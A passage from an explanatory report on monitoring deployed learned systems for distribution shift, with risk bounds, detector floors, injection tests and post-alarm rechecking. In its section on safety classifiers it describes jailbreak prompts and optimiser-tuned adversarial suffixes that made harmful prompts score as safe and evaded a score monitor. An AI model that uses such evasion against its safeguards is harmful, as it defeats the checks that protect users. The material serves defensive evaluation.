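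When the detection time is random, the condition involves the average of an exponential function of that time. Like the losses that compound with delay, this average can be infinite. At these rates, it is infinite if the detection time is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten seconds or more. Fu and colleagues avoid this by restarting every controller on a schedule, whether or not there has been an alarm, so no attack can last longer than one working period.

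If n controllers take turns and each needs time t_r to restart, each works for t_r/(n − 1) at a time. With a five-second restart, two controllers each work for five seconds at a time, and six each work for one second. Even an attack that the monitor never detects ends within that time, provided the attacker can't take over the switch, as Fu and colleagues assume. However, a scheduled restart does nothing about a distribution shift, because a clouded lens is still clouded afterwards. The schedule would have to include a step that removes or reveals the cause, such as cleaning the lens or testing the system on cases with known answers, as clinical laboratories do with control samples.

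## Stating the end-to-end probability bound

Once an engineer has a limit on the harm per step, a latency and a fallback that can still recover, they can combine them into an end-to-end bound. This bound limits the probability of any violation over a whole mission, including the time before the alarm and after the switch to the fallback.

### The four-term bound

Suppose the data change at some step of a mission, and the system switches to its fallback right after the alarm. Let L be the latency, so that the exposure lasts more than L steps with probability at most δ. The **four-term bound** is

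P(any violation) ≤ R_before + L × p1 + δ + R_fallback.

R_before is the nominal risk before the onset, which is e0 times the number of steps before it. R_fallback is the probability of a violation after the switch. The proof sorts violations by when they happen:

1. The system is already on its fallback. The probability of such a violation is at most R_fallback.
2. The system is in normal operation and the change has not come yet. The probability is at most R_before.
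3. The system is in normal operation on one of the first L steps after the onset. Each of these steps has a violation with probability at most p1, so the probability is at most L × p1.
4. The system is in normal operation more than L steps after the onset. The exposure has then exceeded the latency, which has probability at most δ.

Every violation belongs to one of these cases, so by the union bound, the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the cases' probabilities. The bound holds however the cases depend on each other, even if the changes that cause the most violations are also the hardest to detect. If the switch takes s steps, L + s replaces L in the second term.

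The table applies the bound to Example B, with a latency of 50 steps, δ = 0.001 and a fallback as safe as the nominal system. The change comes halfway through the 10,000 steps.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal risk before the onset | 5,000 steps × 0.000001 | 0.005 |
| Latency times p1 | 50 steps × 0.001 | 0.050 |
| Chance that the exposure exceeds the latency | δ | 0.001 |
| Risk under the fallback | at most 5,000 steps × 0.000001 | 0.005 |
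| Total | | 0.061 |

The total is 0.061 wherever the onset falls, because the nominal and fallback terms together cover at most 10,000 steps, so they add up to at most 0.01. This requires the limit of one in a million to hold at each step whatever happened before it. If it holds only on average over histories, a step before the onset may be counted twice, once for normal operation and once for the fallback, and the two terms could add up to 0.02.

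A CUSUM with an alarm level of 13.8 achieves this latency if the change moves a normally distributed signal by about 1.3 standard deviations. At that alarm level, the chance of a false alarm during the mission is about 1%. False alarms add no separate term to the bound, but they switch the system to its fallback, with whatever loss that brings.

Most of the total comes from the 50 exposed steps. Cutting the latency to ten steps lowers the total to 0.021, while making δ ten times smaller lowers it by less than 0.001.

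An engineer who trusts the average exposure can replace the two middle terms with the mean-delay bound. The CUSUM above has an average exposure of about 17 steps, so the total becomes 0.010 + 0.017 = 0.027. Converting the average into a latency first with Markov's inequality, which Veeravalli and Banerjee also apply to detection delays, is a mistake because it makes the bound much looser. Even with the best choice of L, which is 130, the two middle terms add up to 0.26 instead of 0.017.

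### When changes are rare

The total of 0.061 assumes that a change happens. If changes happen in a known 1% of missions, the two middle terms apply only to those missions:

0.01 + 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 0.0105.

Without a monitor, a change at the first step would make a violation almost certain, so the total would be about 0.02. The monitor therefore cuts the risk added by changes from 0.01 to 0.0005.

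The total is not very sensitive to errors in the 1% figure. If three of 300 past missions had a change, the estimate is 1% and its upper 95% confidence limit is about 2.6%. At 2.6%, the total is 0.0113. The greater danger is a kind of change that never occurred in those missions, because the record doesn't show how often to expect it. In that case, the safe figure is 0.061.

### What happens when a premise fails

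The value p1 = 0.001 assumes that the worst case is continuous fog and that this fog looks like the fog in the calibration data. If thicker fog raises p1 to 0.01, the chance of a violation within 50 independent steps is 0.39, and the total is 0.41. With no limit on the shift, p1 could be 1, and the bound gives no information.

The value of δ applies only to changes that move the monitored signal. Suppose one harmful change in ten doesn't move it, like the competitor opening next door in the demand-forecasting example. Then δ is at least about 0.1, and the total rises to 0.16. For changes that the engineer knows the monitor can't detect, the bound is 1.

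Some recent monitors have no proven value of δ. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) both study safety certificates, which are functions of the system's state that bound the chance of failure as long as their expected change from step to step stays within a limit. The monitor looks for evidence that the limit no longer holds. Both papers prove a bound on the probability of a false alarm, however often the monitor checks, but the four-term bound contains no false-alarm probability. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy both guarantees with δ = 1. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* explicitly leaves the monitor's accuracy to experiments. To use either paper's monitor in the four-term bound, an engineer has to find its latency separately.

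The latency also has to hold for early changes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas showed that this is a problem for monitors without normal data from before the launch. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves a similar result for detectors with a very strict false-alarm limit. For example, a monitor in Example A might have no reference data and have to keep its false-alarm probability below one in 10,000 for normally distributed scores with any mean. If the mean rises by 1 after five steps, this monitor has at most a 7% chance of ever raising an alarm, so δ is at least 0.93 for this onset.

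If the fallback uses the same fogged camera, the shift may raise its violation rate to one in a thousand as well, making a violation almost certain over thousands of steps. Even a small effect matters, because the system may spend most of the mission on its fallback. If the change comes at the first step and raises the fallback's violation rate to one in 100,000, the fallback term grows to 0.1 and the total to 0.15.

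Switching to the fallback can also cause a distribution shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies a controller that shares its environment with agents that react to it, such as other vehicles. If engineers calibrate a safety margin on data from a controller without that margin and then add it, the controller moves differently, the other agents respond differently, and the calibration data no longer match. The paper calls this an endogenous distribution shift and looks for a margin that still holds for the behaviour it produces. Similarly, if the fallback suddenly slows a car, the drivers behind it may behave in ways that never appeared in data from normal driving, so an engineer should estimate R_fallback from runs in which the fallback was active.

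A backup policy that sometimes fails is acceptable if the risk budget includes its failures. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026), if the backup policy keeps the system safe with probability at least 1 − α, and the total risk may be at most ε, then the risk of failing before the backup has the system in its safe set may be at most (ε − α)/(1 − α). For ε = 0.061 and α = 0.01, this is 0.0515. The guarantee applies separately to each check of whether the system can continue. Covering a whole mission requires a union bound over all the checks, which leaves a smaller risk allowance for each one and makes the system more cautious.

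In Example B the system stays on its fallback after the alarm, so a second change can cause harm only through the fallback. If the system instead recalibrates and returns to normal operation, each further change adds 0.051 to the bound, and four changes in one mission bring it to 0.214.

Temporary changes are worse because the alarm may never go off, as with the loose cable. If there is fog for five steps out of every 100, the mission has 500 foggy steps, and the bound is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51.

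*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) analyses missions with several temporary changes and counts a detection as successful if the alarm comes within a fixed number of steps after the start of any change. Each change must last at least that long, so the analysis excludes the five-step fog if the window is 50 steps. The measure adds up the chances of success over all the changes, so with two changes, a score of 1 could mean that the detector has only a 50% chance of catching each. For a single change, however, the paper's worst-case success probability for a window of L steps is what the four-term bound needs, and δ is 1 minus that probability.

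Tajer and Heydari, like many researchers, calculate the chance of detection only for missions in which the monitor has raised no alarm before the change. This does no harm if the system stays on its fallback after any alarm, because a mission with a false alarm then has no exposed steps. But if an operator dismisses a false alarm, returns to normal operation and switches the monitor off, the delay bound does not cover that mission. If 1% of missions have a false alarm, they can add up to 0.01 to δ, raising the total to as much as 0.071. The engineer should either keep the system on its fallback or restart the monitor and prove that its latency still holds.

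Huang and Veeravalli define δ as a share of all missions, not only those that survive without a false alarm, and they count an early alarm as a success. This suits the whole-mission total, but it understates the risk for an operator who asks halfway through how well protected the system is now. If only 37% of missions reach that point without a false alarm, a δ of 0.001 allows a late alarm in up to 0.27% of the missions that do.

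If past data trigger the change, the bound on δ has to hold for every history, as it does for CUSUM.

### A floor for every detector that acts first

The four-term bound is an upper limit, and a better monitor can lower it only by a limited amount. If the system acts at each step before the monitor receives that step's evidence, some risk remains with any detector.

Consider the first k steps after the onset. Let Q be the probability that at least one of them has a violation if the system keeps operating normally. Let α be the probability of a false alarm by the end of that window if nothing changes. Let TV be the total variation between k − 1 observations before the change and k − 1 observations after it. The floor follows in four steps:

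1. The system acts on the k-th step before the monitor sees that step's observation. All k steps are therefore exposed unless the alarm comes earlier, from at most k − 1 changed observations.
2. If nothing had changed, the probability of such an alarm would be at most α.
3. The change can raise the probability of any event that depends on these observations by at most TV. The observations from before the onset have the same distribution in both cases, so they add nothing.
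4. The probability of a violation with no alarm in time is at least Q minus the probability of the alarm.

The result is

P(violation on an exposed step) ≥ Q − α − TV.

In Example A with a mean shift of 0.5, the violation rate is 0.217, and Q is 0.914 for k = 10. The total variation between nine scores before the change and nine after it is 0.547. With a false-alarm chance of 0.01, the floor is 0.914 − 0.01 − 0.547 ≈ 0.36. If a violation were fatal in this system, no detector of this kind could bring the risk after a change below about 36%, even if it were designed with exact knowledge of both distributions.

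This floor holds for every onset. The window argument behind the lemma of Liu and colleagues gives a higher floor for the worst onset. Huang and Veeravalli use the same argument for their lower bound on latency. In a mission of 10,000 steps with windows of 17 steps, at least one window has a false-alarm probability of at most 0.000017. If the change comes at the start of that window, the best possible test has a 1.9% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 within the 17 steps. The chance of a violation in the first 18 steps is 98.8%. Subtracting the 1.9% and the 1% for an earlier false alarm leaves a floor of 0.96.

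| Mean shift in Example A | Floor for every onset | Floor for the worst onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 (k = 28) | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 (k = 9 or 10) | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.38 (k = 1) | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.75 (k = 1) | 0.94 |

The floor is high for small shifts because they are hard to detect, and for large shifts because the first exposed step is likely to be a violation, when no monitor yet has any evidence of the shift.

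When violations are rare, as in Example B, subtraction gives too weak a lower bound, and the formula E[V] = p1 × E[N] gives a better one. For a signal that shifts by 1.3 standard deviations, no monitor with an average run length of a million has a worst-case average exposure below about 15 steps, because CUSUM is optimal for this criterion. If p1 is exactly 0.001 on every exposed step, whatever happened before, the chance of a violation before the alarm is about 0.015 in the worst case. The mean-delay version of the bound allows 0.017 for the same term, so it can be tightened only slightly for this signal and false-alarm limit.

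Tajer and Heydari study the extreme case where only an alarm on the first changed observation counts as a success. They confirm that the best rule here is Shewhart's chart, which looks at one observation at a time. With an average run length of a million, it detects a shift of one standard deviation on the first step with a probability of about 0.009%, and a shift of five standard deviations with a probability of 60%. With longer windows, the best rule for their average measure combines the evidence for all possible onsets within the most recent steps, and its alarm threshold depends on the observations in those steps.

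### Screening each input before acting

The floor depends on the system acting before the monitor has seen the current step's evidence. A monitor that checks each input before the system acts on it can use evidence from k steps instead of k − 1, and the additional input may be the one that would cause the violation. Suppose all collisions in Example B come from visibly blurred images, which appear once in a million steps before the change. A screen that blocks blurred images prevents every collision, starting with the first changed step. Before the change, it blocks an image in only about 1% of missions, so it also satisfies a strict false-alarm limit.

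The limit on false alarms is harder to meet when violations are common. In Example A, one normal step in ten is a violation, so a screen that blocked them all would intervene on one normal step in ten. Even if a monitor could see the score before acting, the floor for a shift of 0.5 would fall only from 0.36 to 0.33 with the false-alarm chance held at 1%. The operator can tolerate many more blocked steps than false alarms, because a blocked step puts the system on the fallback for one step, not for the rest of the mission.

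*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) builds a guarantee on this idea. A generator, which can be any controller or model, proposes an action. The system executes the action only if it is in the set that the screen has approved, and otherwise engages the fallback. A harmful proposal gets through only when the screen wrongly approves it. The paper bounds the probability of such an error at each step, whatever happened before and whatever the generator is. Replacing the generator during a run would change the situations the system meets, but not the bounds. The paper accounts for the safety of the fallback once, at design time.

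A shift that affects only the generator then doesn't need to be detected, so there is no latency. In a mission of 10,000 steps, a screen that wrongly approves a harmful proposal with probability at most one in a million per step adds at most 0.01 to the risk. This bound holds only if the screen's error rate stays that low after the shift. If the screen relies on the same camera and the lens clouds over, the screen may start to approve harmful actions, and the engineer again needs a monitor or a limit on p1. Screening the inputs also doesn't address the competitor next door.

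Sinha and colleagues' theorem for Fallback-Safe MPC is close to a four-term bound with only δ left, the chance that the monitor misses the fault. The planner removes the nominal and fallback terms, and the requirement that the alarm come no later than the first perception fault removes the term for exposed steps.

### Certifying the whole switching system

An engineer can also skip the separate terms and test the finished system, with its controller, monitor and fallback together. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, do this for a simulated vehicle that has to overtake a slower one while another approaches in the opposite direction. The system switches between a nominal controller, which ignores the other vehicles, and a learned safe policy. Their method has two phases. The first sets the switching rule:

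1. Train a value function, which gives each state a number that should be positive if the system can still avoid failure from there. Train the safe policy along with it.
2. From 10,000 calibration states, run the safe policy and record how far the learned value overestimates the safety that the policy achieves. Use conformal prediction to turn these errors into a correction.
3. During operation, predict the next state under the nominal controller and subtract the correction from its value. If the result is zero or less, use the safe policy for this step.

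This calibration does not guarantee that the system is safe because, as Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge, the new switching rule may lead the vehicle into states unlike those in the calibration data. The nominal controller alone collided or left the road in 46% of 50 test runs. Five filters, trained in the same way from different random starting points, reduced this to between 2% and 22%. The worst of the five had the largest correction, so it handed control to the safe policy most readily. The safe policy had trained mainly on states near danger, and Tabbara and colleagues suspect that it behaved unpredictably when it took over far from danger. An ensemble that picked the filter with the safest estimate at each step had violations in 4% of runs.

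In the second phase, which certifies the result, Tabbara and colleagues fix the switching rule, run the complete system from N starting states drawn independently from the deployment distribution, and count the k runs that fail. They then describe the probability that a new run stays safe with a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1.

The proof sets the conformal error level after the failures are counted, but the usual conformal argument requires that level to be fixed in advance. The distribution is still useful because its lower 5% point is the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard 95% confidence limit for a proportion. With two failures in 50 runs, the failure probability is at most 12.1% at 95% confidence.

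This approach needs no value for p1, no latency and no assumption about how the signal relates to the harm. It covers slow switches, fallbacks that sometimes fail and feedback between the controller and its surroundings, because all of these happen in the test runs. It can also need few test runs. If 48 independent missions in Example B pass without a violation, the risk per mission is at most 6.1% with 95% confidence, which matches the four-term bound. Lowering the bound to 1.05% at the same confidence takes 284 missions without a violation.

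The certificate covers only changes that occur in the samples, at the rate they occur there. Suppose 1% of sampled missions contain a change, and the monitor is so poor that they all end in a collision. The true risk is then about 2%. There is a 38% chance that 48 sampled missions all pass, and the certificate of 6.1% would be correct for missions drawn the same way. But if a new type of lens starts to fail in every mission, the risk is close to 100%, and the certificate no longer applies. The four-term bound would still be 6.1% if its premises held for the new fault.

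A certificate also applies to only one fixed system. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that changing a controller that uses a conformal safety margin changes the distribution of its trajectories, so a margin calibrated under the old controller may not be valid under the new one. Raising the alarm level or retraining the safe policy has the same effect, so the engineer needs new test runs after each change.

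The two methods work well together if engineers insert changes into the test missions. For each kind of change, they run the complete system with that change and count the failures. If all 58 of 58 such missions pass, the risk in a mission with that change is at most 5.1% with 95% confidence. This bound can replace all four terms for that change, and engineers can weight it by how often the change is likely to occur. Changes that nobody thought to simulate still need the four-term bound, with a limit on p1 that does not depend on the simulation.

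Moustakides warns that inserting the change at a time unrelated to the observations amounts to assuming that the data never trigger the change, which favours detectors designed for that case. If calm spells make a delivery robot speed up, the test should insert the change then.

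## Testing the bound and tracing exposed decisions

The figures for latency, δ and p1 in the four-term bound depend on assumptions that a real system may not meet. An engineer can test these figures by injecting shifts into recorded or simulated data, where the onset and the true values are known. Even a bound that passes this test allows some bad decisions before the alarm, so the operator also needs a way to find them afterwards.

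### The injection test

1. Fix the monitor, its alarm level and the fallback. Use test data that played no part in setting the alarm level.
2. Choose several sizes of each kind of shift, from severe ones down to ones so small that the mission may end before the alarm. Include the costliest shift from the delay-times-harm calculation, a gradual drift and an intermittent fault.
3. Choose several onsets, such as the first step, a few hundred steps in, and after thousands of normal steps. If past data can trigger shifts in the real system, add onsets that follow the same trigger.
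4. For each combination of shift and onset, run many independent streams until the alarm or the end of the mission.
5. For each run, record the exposed steps and the violations on them. If the alarm never comes, record an unlimited delay.
6. Compare the share of runs that exceed the latency with δ, the violation rate on exposed steps with p1, and the average number of violations with its bound.

Some runs will have a false alarm before the onset. These runs have no exposed steps, so including them in the latency calculation makes a monitor with frequent false alarms look fast. It is safer to report them separately and calculate latency only from runs that reach the onset without an alarm.

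### How many runs a latency claim needs

Suppose the claim is that the exposure exceeds L steps with probability at most 1%. If the true probability were higher, the chance that 299 independent runs all stayed within L steps would be below 0.99^299, or 4.95%. So 299 runs with no exceedance support the claim with 95% confidence. If one run exceeds L steps, the same confidence requires 473 runs, and if two do, it requires 628.

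A test with five shifts and four onsets has 20 combinations and needs 299 runs for each, or 5,980 in total. If every run passes, the 95% confidence applies to the worst combination, because a system with even one bad combination would have less than a 5% chance of passing.

The engineer does not have to fix L in advance. The longest of 299 recorded delays is a valid latency at the 1% level, with the same 95% confidence. A missed detection counts as an unlimited delay, so 299 runs with even one miss can't support any finite latency at this level.

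The same runs provide much less information about the average delay, because they cannot rule out that 1% of shifts go undetected for a whole mission of 10,000 steps, which could raise the average by as much as 100 steps. Test results are therefore more useful for supporting a latency than an average delay.

### Errors that hide long delays

A common error is to test only shifts that start at the first step. This is the worst case for CUSUM, but it can be the best case for a monitor that loses evidence during normal operation. On ImageNet-C, testing only early shifts would have made the older martingale look like the better monitor, although it was much slower to detect shifts after a long normal run.

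Another error is to average the delay over detected shifts only. For a shift of 0.5 in Example A, a CUSUM with the usual alarm level has an average exposure of about 110 steps. If each test stream contains only 100 shifted steps, no recorded delay can exceed 100, and the average over detected shifts will be lower than that. Raising the alarm level can reduce this average, because the slowest detections become misses and are excluded from it.

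Testing only severe shifts is just as misleading. For the near-miss monitor in Example B, testing only the most severe change would understate worst-case expected collisions by a factor of about 30.

### A test on safety classifiers

A safety classifier scores the prompts that people send to a language model, so that the system can block harmful ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor on four such classifiers. The monitor computes the KS distance between the latest 100 or 200 scores and the same number from the start of the stream, and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold.

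Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The experiment covered five kinds of shift, with 20 random repetitions of each combination of classifier, shift and window size, for 800 runs in total. Each run also had a control stream with no shift. A detection counted only if the alarm came at or after the onset of the shift and the control stream triggered no alarm.

By this standard, the monitor detected 694 of the 800 shifts, or 86.8%. The other 106 shifted streams also set off an alarm, but those runs failed because the alarm came before the onset, the control stream set one off too, or both. The average delay was 39.7 steps with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one. These delays leave out the onset step, so the exposure is one step longer.

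The table shows the average delay over both window sizes for four of the shifts.

| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Harmful prompts in Singlish | Public jailbreak prompts | Prompts with adversarial suffixes | Control streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
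| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

The longest detection delay depends on both the classifier and the shift, so a delay measured on one pair is a poor guide to another. The fifth shift hid harmful text inside long harmless documents, but the test software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still raised its alarm within 24 to 47 steps on average, because the documents looked unusual. Engineers should therefore check that the harmful content in an injected shift reaches the model.

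These delays can't go into the formula for expected violations. As Leong points out, the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy, because most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless. Also, even if no run exceeded the claimed latency, twenty runs per combination would support the claim only at the 14% level.

#### Weak shifts and targeted attacks

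In the main test, shifted prompts completely replaced normal traffic. Leong also simulated streams of 5,000 steps in which only a fraction of the prompts came from the shifted distribution. The KS monitor detected at least 80% of shifts only when that fraction reached 20%. At 12%, it detected 55% of shifts, with a delay of 1,421 steps. If that delay is the average over detected shifts, counting each miss as 5,000 steps raises the average to about 3,000. A CUSUM monitor detected every shift at 12%, after 88 steps, and needed about 930 steps at 4%. The simulation drew its scores from a fitted normal distribution and started every monitor when the shift began, so delays in real use could be longer.

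The monitor did worst against a targeted attack. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that an optimiser had tuned until DeBERTa rated the prompts as safe. The monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. A successful attack makes the scores look like those of harmless prompts, so it removes the evidence as it causes the harm. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's scores, and the monitor of those scores detected the attack in 14 of 40 runs. Comparing DeBERTa's score with Text-Moderation's flagged 46 of another 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa rated as safe. A signal from a model that the attacker did not target is therefore much more closely linked to this kind of harm.

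#### What the system recovered after the alarm

After an alarm, the system tries to restore 90% coverage with weighted conformal prediction. This method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. To estimate the weights without new labels, Leong trained a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones by the classifier's internal representation of them, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. Coverage on paraphrased prompts was as follows:

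| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting helped only DeBERTa. For the other three, the representations had so many dimensions that the simple model could separate old and new prompts perfectly. Every calibration example then received the minimum weight of 0.1, so reweighting changed almost nothing, and the system gave no warning of this failure.

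Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure the effect on coverage for the other shifts, or how often the prediction sets after compression contained both labels. Such sets would cover the true label without helping anyone decide between the two.

An alarm on Llama Guard would have switched the system to a fallback with a violation rate of 81% instead of the guaranteed 10%. This rate is the R_fallback term in the four-term bound, so an injection test should continue well past the alarm to measure it as well.

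#### Limits of the false-alarm figures

The threshold was the 97th percentile of the highest reading from each of 50 streams without a shift, so about 3% of control streams should have had a false alarm. The measured rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Leong explains that a percentile this high is noisy when estimated from only 50 values. The measured rates are also not an independent test of the threshold, because the 500 prompts in the control streams also appeared in the data that set it.

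Ordinary traffic can also look like a shift. When the harmless prompts came from a mixture of sources, including computer code and creative writing, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on the mixed traffic was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another. Leong did not resolve the difference and makes no claim about CUSUM's robustness.

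The study also tried a betting monitor that starts a new bet at every step and keeps the latest 50. With the same settings throughout, it raised false alarms on at most 1% of streams for every classifier. Leong cautions that this rate was measured, not proven as a limit. The test streams were drawn from the same 500 scores that served as the reference. The argument for the nominal limit also covers only 50 steps, because each new bet adds its own chance of a false alarm. With a limit of 5%, the same argument over 500 steps allows a false-alarm rate of up to 50%.

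### Which past decisions to recheck

When a real alarm comes, nobody knows when the shift began, or which earlier decisions were exposed. If the monitor's latency is L steps, the last L decisions up to the alarm include every exposed one with probability at least 1 − δ. For a shift of 1 in Example A, this means rechecking the last 66 decisions, of which about 28 were exposed on average. But the same monitor takes about 220 steps to detect a shift of 0.5, so rechecking only 66 decisions would miss most of the exposed ones.

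Post-detection inference estimates the onset from the data instead. It produces a confidence set, a set of steps that contains the true onset with a stated probability. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) presents a general version that works with any monitor that can be run on simulated data.

The guarantee applies only when the alarm comes after the change. When the average run length is finite, this restriction is provably unavoidable for any set of steps up to the alarm, because the alarm may come before the change. The restriction matters little for rechecking, since a false alarm leaves no exposed decisions to find.

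The general version needs a description of the possible distributions before and after the change. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, removed this requirement. To find the earliest plausible onset, they test every step t up to the alarm:

1. Assume that the change happened at step t. All data from t to the alarm then come from the changed distribution and are exchangeable.
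2. Rank each score from t onwards among those since t. If the change really came later than t, the first scores in this stretch are normal and the later ones are not, so the later ranks tend to be too high or too low.
3. Bet against even ranks, starting with one unit of wealth.
4. Reject t if the wealth ever exceeds 1/(α × r), where α is the permitted error and r is the probability that the monitor would reach step t without a false alarm.

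The steps that the test does not reject form the confidence set. Dividing by r, the probability that a normal run reaches step t without a false alarm, accounts for the condition that the alarm came after the change. With α = 0.1, the wealth must exceed 10 to reject step t if false alarms are impossible, and 20 if half of all normal runs would have ended before step t. For monitors that use only ranks, the engineer can estimate r by running the monitor on random numbers.

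The earliest step in the set separates the decisions that need rechecking from those that do not. Saha and Ramdas simulated a bottling line that should carry only white wine, with red wine entering from bottle 400. They scored each bottle by the error of a quality model trained on white wines. After the alarm, the earliest plausible onset was bottle 387, so the winery could release the first 386 bottles with 90% confidence and inspect the rest, which included only 13 white wines.

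At 90% confidence, someone has to accept up to a 10% chance that the true onset was earlier than the set allows, in which case some affected bottles would go out. The method also assumes that the data after the change are exchangeable, which is not true of readings from a sensor that keeps getting worse. A fast alarm leaves little data from after the change, so the onset is harder to locate, although there are fewer exposed decisions to find.

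A similar test that works backwards from each candidate step gives the latest plausible onset. The system can recalibrate on data from after that step, with little risk of mixing in normal data.

#### How laboratories trace bad results

Clinical laboratories face the same question when a control sample fails. Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*, explain that the international standard ISO 15189 requires a laboratory to assess the impact on any results it has reported since the last acceptable control. This limits the search to results reported after that control, although a control can miss a fault that the next one detects.

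Retesting patients' samples is recommended after a breakdown. A laboratory can retest 10% of the series, retest a number of samples equal to the square root of the series' size, or work back through the series to find when the fault began to affect results.

For a series of 100, both formulas give ten samples. If the fault affected only the last 20 results, ten samples chosen at random would miss it 9.5% of the time. Starting from the most recent result avoids this as long as the fault was still present at the end. If the fault persists once it starts and each retest reveals it clearly, repeatedly halving the remaining range finds the first affected result in about seven retests.

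Retesting requires a sample that has not changed and an analyser that works again. Giannoli and colleagues note that bicarbonate may not be stable enough and that blood gas analysis cannot be repeated. Even then, a corrected result helps only if the doctor has not yet acted on the wrong one, which is why Max E(Nuf) counts results that are unlikely to be corrected in time.

### Holding decisions back

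Bracketed quality control avoids much of this retesting. The laboratory holds each batch of results until the next scheduled control passes, then reports them. If the control fails, nobody outside the laboratory has seen the batch. A fault too small for the control to catch can still affect reported results.

Costa-Pallaruelo and colleagues designed such a scheme for a Barcelona hospital laboratory that runs around the clock. A strict check at the start of the day has to catch at least 90% of important errors. Later checks are more lenient, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a good batch. Each batch is a quarter of a test's daily workload, so the maximum batch size ranges from 12 to 100 samples depending on the test. If samples arrive evenly, a result waits three hours on average and up to six. Checking twice as often would halve the wait but require twice as many control measurements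 and reject more good batches.

The same idea works with any monitor. Suppose the system holds each decision for h steps and cancels all held decisions when the alarm sounds. If the exposure lasts N steps, the system releases N − h affected decisions, or none if N is at most h. The table applies this to Example A with a shift of 1 and a CUSUM with an alarm level of 13.8, using a standard approximation for the spread of the delay.

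| Decisions held | Average affected decisions released | Expected violations released, at most | Chance that any affected decision is released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 11 | 100% |
| 10 | 18 | 7.0 | over 99% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 30 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 36% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4% |

Holding ten decisions prevents only about a third of the violations and almost never prevents all of them. The full benefit comes when h is at least the latency L, because an affected decision is then released with probability at most δ, however high p1 is. This removes the term L × p1 from the four-term bound. In Example B, a 50-step hold would cut the total from 0.061 to 0.011.

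An aircraft can't postpone an avoidance manoeuvre by 50 steps, so this option isn't available in Example B. It doesn't suit daily demand forecasts either, since holding 30 of them means waiting a month. A lender that makes 100 decisions a day could hold 50 of them for half a day with little harm, and a winery can leave bottles in its warehouse for longer.

Some systems can hold only some of their decisions. Giannoli and colleagues accept that a laboratory may release urgent results, such as troponin for a suspected heart attack, before the closing control if it has documented the risk. The operator can hold the routine decisions and recheck the urgent ones after release, since a late correction is still better than none.
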